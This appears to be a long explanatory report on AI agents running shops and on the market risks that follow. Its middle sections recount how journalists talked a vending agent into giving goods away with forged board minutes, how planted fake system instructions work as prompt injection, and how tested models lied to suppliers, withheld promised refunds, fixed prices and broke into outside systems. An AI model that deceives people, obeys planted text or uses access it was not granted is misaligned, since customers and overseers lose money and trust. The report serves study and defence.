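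Both views could also be partly right. If agents pass the tests in the first two rows and firms still have people approve every purchase, the forecasts of rapid progress and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption will both have been accurate. This seems the most likely outcome for 2027, since models have improved much faster than companies have reorganised. If agents stop improving, however, owners could be keeping human managers simply because the agents can't do the job, so slow adoption would be little evidence of how quickly organisations change.

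The last row will be the hardest to judge, because a shop's accounts can show that it broke even but not who ran it. Only a log of every human intervention can show that. Andon Labs published enough about Luna's first dismissal for outsiders to see that people had prompted it, but an ordinary shop owner would have no reason to publish anything similar.

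## Agents that are cheated and agents that cheat

An agent that controls a firm's money can lose it to people who lie to it, or lie to others to make more. So far, the agents running real vending machines have mostly been too trusting. In simulations, several newer models trying to reach the highest balance have cheated customers and suppliers.

### Free snacks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent Claudius, its shopkeeping agent, to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Anthropic's own employees were losing interest in tricking the agent, and the company wanted to test it on people the company didn't control. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the test in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted.

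The machine was a cabinet with a touch screen and a fridge bolted to its side. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius depended on people to tell it what was inside. Stern shelved the deliveries and recorded them. Claudius did the same job as in Anthropic's office.

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few journalists could message it. Then the paper gave nearly 70 journalists access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University. It eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then made up a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging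 for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. It also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for the cash.

A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so it should have needed a person's approval even under Claudius's later $80 purchase limit. Either someone approved it or nobody was enforcing the rule. People running an experiment may well approve a silly order to see what happens, so the loss is a poor estimate of what an ordinary firm would lose.

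After a week, Anthropic switched to a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent from its own offices. Seymour ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, listing people from the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

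The supervisor delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Seymour heard about the board from Claudius, and apparently neither agent checked with Andon Labs, which could have told them that the board didn't exist.

Stern gives no final total. In her headline, she puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, which is less than the first week's deficit, probably because the PlayStation was returned to the shop.

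Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window filled up. That could explain why it gave in after 140 messages. It explains less well why the forged minutes worked, because the agents needed to find out who had the right to give them orders, and a longer memory wouldn't have helped with that. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. The company had added no new defences against this kind of trick.

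Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an office agent that offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, the agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. He asked it to redo the calculation, and it agreed to give him $50,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. The agent later asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders, which avoided the $49,000 loss.

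### Why an agent with a bank account is exposed

Long gave Claudius her forgery openly, in a conversation. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the agent reads for its job, such as an invoice, a product page or an email. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent obeys the hidden instructions as if its principal had written them.

Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in outside text, works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, a customer's complaint and a supplier's web page as text in the same context window. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but this is learned behavior, and a model can misjudge where an instruction came from. A conventional stock program treats a supplier's message as data and cannot carry out instructions written in it.

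The harm planted text can do depends on the agent's tools. If a chatbot follows it and gives a bad answer, the person reading the answer may notice, but an agent with a company card can send money before anyone checks. A shop can't prevent this by blocking strangers' messages, because reading them is a large part of the agent's work.

Attackers can also keep trying. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to fool the agent several times a day at each of its office machines. If an agent faces three independent attempts a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one, the chance that at least one succeeds within a month is about 60%. Someone who finds a trick that works can then reuse it or tell colleagues. An error rate of 1% may therefore be acceptable with honest customers but too high for an agent that handles the company's money unsupervised.

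### A simulated market of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University studied manipulation on a larger scale. They built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

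An order counts as a success only if it includes every item and feature the customer asked for. The researchers set the value of a successful order at twice the average price of the items, and the customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. If the dishes cost $12 on average, an agent that buys them for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $14 for its customer. If it pays $10 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer loses $10.

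GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. The most striking weakness was that every model tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. A business in such a market would gain more by responding faster than by improving its food.

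When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total gain to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to more unsuitable businesses fills the context window and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

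For the manipulation tests, they compared a restaurant that simply described its food with restaurants that tried five kinds of trick:

- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants
- planted text posing as a system instruction to choose this restaurant
- planted text posing as an emergency alert that competitors were closed or under investigation

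Vulnerabilities appeared across the models. People fall for fake awards too, and an agent could check an award with the organisation that gives it. The planted instructions are a problem only for agents. An agent should ignore them rather than check whether they are true, because a restaurant has no authority to instruct a customer's agent.

These models are at least a year old, and the customers and restaurants are artificial. Newer models may well resist the same tricks, but progress hasn't been steady. In May 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers in a simulation about 30 times as much money as the model it replaced. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership".

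### Limits, approvals and fixed rules

A firm can't count on an agent that never falls for anything, but it can restrict what a fooled agent is able to do.

| Safeguard | What it would have done in the newsroom | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Blocked the PlayStation, but not the giveaways | Large honest orders have to wait |
| Human approval above a threshold | Given somebody the chance to refuse the PlayStation | Staff time, and attention that fades with repetition |
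| Fixed rule outside the model, such as a minimum price in the checkout software | Stopped Claudius cutting prices to zero, whatever anybody told it | No clearance sales until a person changes the rule |
| Separation of duties | Kept the agent that chats with customers from changing prices or approving purchases | Slower service, and more software to maintain |

A limit on each purchase isn't enough, since an attacker can ask for ten small purchases instead of a large one. Suppose a shop places 100 orders a month, 90 of them for less than $80, and a person needs four minutes to check each order. Checking them all takes nearly seven hours, while checking only the ten large ones takes 40 minutes but lets the agent spend up to $7,200 a month unchecked. If the owner also sets a limit of $200 a day and somebody looks at the account every morning, a successful trick costs at most $200 before the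 next check.

The approver needs information that didn't come from the agent. If Claudius asks for permission to buy a games console and says the board wants one, a person who reads only that request may approve it without knowing that the board doesn't exist.

Separation of duties fails for the same reason if two agents share the same story, as they did in the newsroom. It would work better if the agent that talks to customers could only fill in a form with the product, quantity, supplier and price, and a second program paid for orders that met fixed conditions. The program would never see the customer's message, so no customer could persuade it to make an exception. It would also miss good reasons for one, so a loyal customer whose order arrived broken would have to wait for a person to handle it.

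Fixed rules are limited because somebody has to think of them beforehand. A minimum price in the checkout stops an agent from giving away crisps, but doesn't stop it from promising $50,000 of store credit unless the rule covers credit too. Anthropic describes the problem as designing guardrails general enough to catch unexpected behaviour without making the agent useless.

Some rules have only small drawbacks, however. To counter the habit of taking the first offer, a firm could have its payment software refuse any order until the agent has collected three quotes. Purchases would take a little longer, and the firm would occasionally lose a bargain to another buyer.

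Other models can also monitor the agents, though this is a weaker option. At Andon Labs, monitoring agents read short, overlapping stretches of each shop agent's messages and report obvious problems, but they have too little context to check whether a claim is true. The firm also has a reasoning model review long stretches of the history later, but by then the agent may have spent the money.

### Lying to make a profit

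In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, its simulation of running a vending machine for a year. It told the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its final bank balance. Claude World's summary of the results, *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reports an average of $8,017.59. The previous record, set by Gemini 3 Pro, was $5,478.16.

The model's high score came partly from cheating. A simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. Andon Labs later showed part of the model's reasoning at a conference held by AI Engineer (2026). The model wrote that the sum was small and that it had said it would pay, "but also, every dollar counts". It added that answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among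 its successful strategies and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars that way.

It lied to suppliers as well. It got a 40% discount from one by claiming to order more than 500 units a month from them exclusively. In fact, it had bought from their competitors too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier after that. It also cited competitors' quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of crisps, but the simulation's records contain no such quotes.

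In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, the model sold stock to a competitor that had run out, at a markup of 22% to 75%. Charging a desperate buyer a high price is harsh but needn't involve a lie. The model also organised price-fixing, which matters more when many firms use similar agents. According to the business magazine Inc., Andon Labs concluded that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

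#### Did it know it was a game?

The model seems to have recognized that the year was simulated, since it called it "the simulation" and referred to "in-game time" when it made plans. If it understood that Bonnie didn't exist, cheating her was more like cheating in a video game than like stealing from a customer.

Some evidence supports this excuse. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that a model behaved even worse when they told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. A model that believed its customers were real might therefore behave better. But developers train models in many simulations, some of which are presented as real, and a model running a real shop could mistake it for another simulation. The founders said they wouldn't rely on models to tell the two apart.

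Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes an outside academic, Dr Shevlin, who thinks the models people actually use are less likely to scheme because companies train and test them further for good behaviour. That is plausible for chatbots but less reassuring for agents with money, because some of the misconduct has already appeared outside simulations, including the false invoices from Bottleneck Labs' test and Luna not disclosing that it was an AI when it advertised for staff.

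The instructions also affected whether the models cheated. When Andon Labs told models that it would score them only on ethics, they stopped cheating. When the instructions fell between that and pure profit-seeking, they sometimes cheated. An owner who writes only "maximise profit" therefore risks getting an agent that cheats, though no owner would hire a manager, human or AI, who ignored money.

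### What newer models do

Later models have not become consistently more or less honest. The table below uses Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (both 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It uses TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and TechFeed for the two models tested in July.

| Model and month of report | Treatment of customers and suppliers | Business result |
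|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | No deception found | Far below Opus 4.7; lost heavily to fraudulent suppliers |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist | Below Opus 4.7; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Invented quotes; paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs | Record of $11,182 alone; about $7,000 in the Arena |
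| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Paid $655 in refunds over six Arena runs | About $7,400 in the Arena, in first place |

Opus 4.8 is the most honest of the three Claude models, but when it turned down an unethical plan, it usually seemed to be worried about punishment. It skipped one plan that it thought was "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused similar plans because it considered them wrong. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment may stop when it thinks nobody is checking.

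Fable 5 tended to make excuses, such as reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The firm speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do. A made-up quote is harder to disprove than a false insurance claim, which leaves a paper trail. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into a single test.

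Opus 5 could report problems to management, but every message got the same automated reply and no action followed. In one run it decided to ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Anthropic had said in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model may be honest in most conversations and still cheat when it has a year-long profit target and nobody intervenes.

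The founders told Latent Space that models from OpenAI and Google almost never behaved like the newer Claude models, though they couldn't rule out that those models hid the behavior better. Anybody can count the refunds a model paid without reading its reasoning, and on that measure GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than Opus 5. Andon Labs reported in September 2026 that some of the best models still got good prices from suppliers by lying.

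### Generous, gullible or dishonest

Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness made Claudius too willing to give away the shop's money. Training agents to pursue profit could correct this, but the cheating in Vending-Bench suggests it could also lead them to keep money they owe to customers.

The tension is real but easy to exaggerate, because a generous agent isn't necessarily honest and may lie in order to please. An office agent running on GPT-5 invented a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and, when Andon Labs questioned it, made up the tool's name and technical details. Another agent, asked who made sure its prices were fair, described a pricing team that didn't exist. Its reasoning included a reminder not to make up real names, but it then made up four names. In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that practically all the deception it had found consisted of inventing something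 to please a customer.

Opus 4.8 told suppliers the truth and believed them when they lied. A good human buyer is honest with suppliers without believing their lies. An agent can likewise be honest and still refuse to pay $9,000 for a membership.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that an agent can treat customers fairly and still make money. It paid about $109 in refunds per run, roughly 1.5% of its final balance, and finished ahead of Opus 5, which refunded almost nothing. Fable 5 lied and still earned less than Opus 4.7. These results cover only a few models in one firm's simulation, but they don't support the idea that the most dishonest agent always earns the most.

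Simulations may also make dishonesty look more profitable than it is. Opus 4.6 saved $3.50 by cheating Bonnie and apparently suffered no consequences. Suppose a shop makes $2 a week in profit from a real customer. If she stops buying for two weeks because of a missing refund, the shop loses $4, which is more than it saved. In an office building, she would probably also tell her colleagues.

Some safeguards against cheating are simple. TechRepublic recommends explicit instructions against false claims, and human review when an agent denies a refund or makes a claim to a supplier above a certain value. A firm could also make the promise and the payment a single action, so that the agent can't tell a customer a refund is coming unless the software has sent it. It could require the agent to attach any competing quote it mentions to a supplier. But an agent that must pay whatever it promises will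 lose more money to customers with false complaints, so the refund tool needs its own limit.

### Using access nobody granted

Some agents have gone beyond their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discusses the incident. METR investigated it and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission during tests it had set up wrongly. These were security tests with very capable models, so they are weak evidence of how often a shopkeeping agent would do the same. But a firm that gives an agent a sales target and the passwords to its bank, email and supplier accounts is relying on the agent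 to use that access only for its job. It is safer to give the agent accounts that can't reach anything else, and to make sure somebody can shut them off without the agent's help.

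## What goes wrong when many firms use similar agents

Spending limits and separate accounts protect a firm from its own agent, but some failures are visible only when you look at many firms together. If every café on a street charges 30 cents too much for coffee, each café's accounts look healthy. If 1,000 shops order the wrong bread on the same morning, each owner sees one bad order, which happens now and then. Nobody at any one firm has much reason to investigate either problem.

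The overpriced coffee may be a case of algorithmic collusion, in which pricing systems keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. The bread example is a correlated failure, because many agents go wrong at the same time for the same reason.

### Why two sellers can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same bottled water. If both charge what a monopolist would, they make a combined profit of M a week, or M ÷ 2 each. One shop could instead undercut the other by a cent, take all the customers and make almost M for a week. The other would then cut its price too, and competition would leave both with no profit from then on.

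Whether undercutting pays depends on *w*, the weight a shop puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the high price is worth

M/2 + *w*·M/2 + *w*²·M/2 + … = (M ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − *w*)

When *w* is at least 1/2, keeping the price high is worth at least M, the gain from undercutting once. If M is $200 and *w* is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $1,000, compared with $200 for undercutting.

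A shop with a weight below 1/2 would rather have $50 today than $100 next week, and few owners are that impatient. With *n* sellers the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, so ten shops would each need a weight of 0.9, which is still low for a business that expects to be open next year. High prices are less common than this arithmetic implies, largely because it is hard for sellers to settle on the same price without discussing it and to notice quickly when somebody undercuts it. Pricing software can check a rival's price every few minutes, and similar agents may settle on the same price because they reason alike.

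Economists measure the result with a collusion index:

(π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit under competition, and π_M is their profit if they priced like a monopolist. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

### Programs that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested simple learning programs in a simulated market with two sellers. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been after each combination of the sellers' last prices. It began by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on what had worked. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Across the settings tested, average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

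High prices could have resulted from poor learning, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program retaliated, and then both gradually returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers gave future profits little weight, the index fell sharply, to 0.16 at a weight of 0.35. The theoretical threshold in this market is about 0.4 rather than 1/2, because the products differ and an undercutter doesn't win every customer.

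In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Prices started to rise much earlier, but a shop owner would have gone out of business or given up on the programs before then.

### Language models need less time

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models in almost the same market. A language model's training already includes some information about prices, so it doesn't have to start with random ones. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each was given recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination.

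The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should protect profitability. In the second, they pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. Profits were close to monopoly profits with the first version, while the average profit with the second gives an index of 0.55. An owner could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

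The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let the agent choose again. It set a higher price. When they inserted advice to undercut instead, prices fell by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

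A February 2026 repeat of the experiment used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the index was 4.90 ÷ 11.46, or about 0.43. Profits were lower than the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 earned with the same instructions, but still well above the competitive level.

### Price agreements by email

Those agents could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena they can also use email, and several have simply proposed a cartel.

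Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in February 2026. According to Claude World, it persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions an agreement with only one rival, on the price of water. Among the later models in the five runs Andon Labs reported in June, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It noted that its plan was "technically collusion, which is risky", but went ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

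GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved less scrupulously. In July, it proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost the machines $1.50 a bottle. When its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). This put it in the same position as the undercutting shop in the two-seller example.

Broken agreements benefit customers, who in this case saved a cent. But cheating may be more attractive in the simulation than on a real street, because the year ends and the agents then have nothing left to protect. According to TechFeed, the agents also knew that their rivals were AIs, though human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. An agent might be more careful about proposing a cartel to a human shopkeeper, who could report it.

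Agents have fixed prices in simulated auctions as well as when running vending machines. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all the models tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern of agents coordinating on prices when they can message each other.

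### Few sellers, simple markets, identical models

Calvano's programs kept prices high with as many as four sellers, although sceptics argue that collusion should collapse with more than a few. The index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. People are less successful in laboratory experiments, where they often keep prices high with two sellers, but rarely with three and almost never with four.

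Results for language models vary. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to care about long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five only 3%. Five sellers therefore seem to be enough to protect customers from these agents, which is more reassuring for a large online market than for a village with two petrol stations.

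The objection that the markets are too simple is harder to answer. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. But in all of these experiments, a formula determines what customers buy, and no new firm enters the market in response to high prices. Keppo and colleagues say that large-scale public data isn't available yet because firms have only recently started using language models for pricing.

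The best field evidence comes from older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations compete, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices. Still, the finding is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its own customers.

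#### What happens when the models differ

Real shops will probably buy agents from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether that protects customers. Four sellers used various combinations of the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

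| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT agents had the highest average price of all. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers, which made GPT's index negative. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake this for fierce competition and miss the high prices.

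Mixing two models didn't reliably lower prices. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone. The most encouraging result was the market with one model of each kind, which was nearly competitive on average. However, its difference from the single-model markets is no longer statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures.

Differences in the agents' goals or information may matter more than the brand of model. Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose only 10% above the competitive level when one agent was patient and the other cared about immediate profit, and 7% when one had less data on past prices. Pairing a larger version of a model with a smaller one made almost no difference, as the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

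The high prices Lee's agents charged may not count as collusion, because economists usually treat punishment of sellers who undercut as its defining feature. Calvano's programs punished undercutting. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents rarely did after the first 30 periods, cutting their prices in only about one in five cases when a rival newly undercut them. A seller who dropped its price to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would earn 0.34 a period instead of 0.20, so an owner who noticed would have a good reason to switch to a more aggressive agent. High prices that rest on passivity may therefore last only until a seller takes advantage of them, though until then customers pay the same as under a cartel.

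### A law that looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A breach of the EU rule similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A petrol station that sees its rival's high price across the road and decides on its own to match it usually breaks neither law.

A prosecutor could easily use the emails in Vending-Bench Arena as evidence, because they contain an offer to fix a price and an acceptance. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement at once, but that would be a weak defence because US law treats the agreement itself as the offence. The agents in Lee's market sent no messages, and their instructions only told them to maximise profit. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude and is firmly told that it would not. The merchant would be acting in good faith, but prices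 might still rise.

A court also needs specific conduct to prohibit, and while it can order competitors to stop talking to each other, it can hardly order a shop to ignore prices that everyone can see.

Authorities have had more success when sellers share data through the same company. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including the rents they charged, to make its recommendations. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents. It could still train its models on such data if the data was at least 12 months old. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

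Keppo's results give some support to the theory behind the case, because collusion weakened when one agent had less information about past prices. But a shop's agent can read its rivals' prices on their websites. If several agents raise prices using only public information, a ban on sharing confidential data won't stop them.

New York and California have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them, even if they act only with reckless disregard for what it does. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all kinds of business. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Two cafés that show the same language model each other's menus might meet that definition, but the law applies only if they use it as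 part of an agreement or if somebody pressures a business to adopt the recommended price. California also made it easier for a lawsuit to survive its first stage. This may matter more in practice, because plaintiffs can then demand to see how the software works.

Firms could also tell their agents not to collude, but it is unclear how much that helps. Keppo and colleagues report that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of models that chose how much to produce, and found that a written ban didn't reduce collusion but a separate system that enforced the rules did. Similarly, in the shops, a minimum price in the checkout software would have been safer than an instruction to the agent.

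### When 1,000 shops fail on the same day

Lee's experiment also shows how similarly copies of one model can behave. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00, in all 220 cases, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers then stayed at 3.00, a price so high that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The sellers described the result as a stable cooperative outcome. Because all four sellers in each of those markets had made the same mistake, none of them noticed it.

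Take again 1,000 shops whose agents each have a 1% chance of placing a bad order on a given day, or ten bad orders a day on average. The spread around that average depends on the correlation between the shops' errors, ρ, which is 0 if one shop's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 if they all fail together. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ))

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that places one order a day, and each order has a 1% chance of being bad. On average, there are 10 bad orders a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and more than 20 bad orders occur on fewer than one day in 500. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.3, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 55.

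An average of ten bad orders a day with a standard deviation of 55 could arise if each agent had a 55% chance each day of following a habit it shares with all the others, and that habit went wrong one day in a hundred. Four or five shops would place a bad order on a normal day, but about 550 would on the day the habit went wrong. A wholesaler who had planned for ten, or even 30, would then run out of stock or lorries.

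When shops' errors are independent, a wholesaler that serves more shops sees totals that vary less relative to its size, an effect insurers also depend on. Adding shops doesn't help if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, because the error in the total on a bad day grows along with the number of customers.

#### How often different models make the same mistake

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for shops' orders. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured something similar for exam questions in 2025, when they compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, but the most accurate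 models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Better agents may therefore not solve correlated failure. They will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may fail at the same time. This similarity also weakens the case for using one company's model to check another's, though that should still work better than the arrangement in Anthropic's shop, where the supervisor ran on the same model as the agent it supervised.

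Exam questions are an imperfect guide to how often agents in different shops will make the same mistakes, because two shops see different customers and stock. A rainy weekend that misleads an agent in a seaside café won't also mislead one in an office block. But both might misread a supplier's new invoice format, or be misled by text planted on a website they both read.

### Failures that spread

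In a cascade, a failure spreads because one agent's output is another agent's input. If each bad order causes 0.5 more on average, each original bad order leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 bad orders, including itself. If each causes 0.9 more on average, the total is 10.

Simple pricing programs have already pushed each other's prices up in retail. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering a textbook about flies for more than $1 million. One seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Each rule was sensible enough on its own, and the mistake did no harm because nobody bought the book at that price.

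#### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the regulators' report, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The fall in futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

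In August 2012, software failed at a single firm, the large US trading company Knight Capital. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, and the change reactivated old code there. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

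Shops move more slowly than these markets. The agent at the Stockholm café runs about every half hour, and a wholesaler takes a day to deliver, so there is usually time to cancel an order. Shops also rarely buy bread with borrowed money, whereas traders who have borrowed are forced to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. A bad day for 1,000 cafés would probably cost each café hundreds of dollars rather than millions.

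Other features of the trading failures apply more easily to shops. An inventory agent that orders more whenever a product is selling out everywhere resembles the program that sold according to trading volume, because other agents' orders can cause the shortage it is responding to. Knight's ignored emails resemble the alerts that a busy owner stops reading. Shops are worse off than traders in one respect, because nobody has the authority to cancel 550 bread orders the way the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices after the flash crash.

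### Outages and faulty updates

If thousands of firms depend on one provider, they can all lose their agents in the same minute. When Luna went offline in San Francisco, one gift shop stopped selling. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a shop that used one and kept the other in reserve might have lost both.

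An outage is obvious, and a shop can go back to pen and paper if its staff still know how. A drop in the quality of an agent's work is harder to notice. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Updates can also change an agent's character. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began to withdraw it three days later. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements and user trials looked good. A similar update to shopkeeping agents could make thousands of them give in to customers on the same day, and it would look to each owner as if their customers had become more persuasive.

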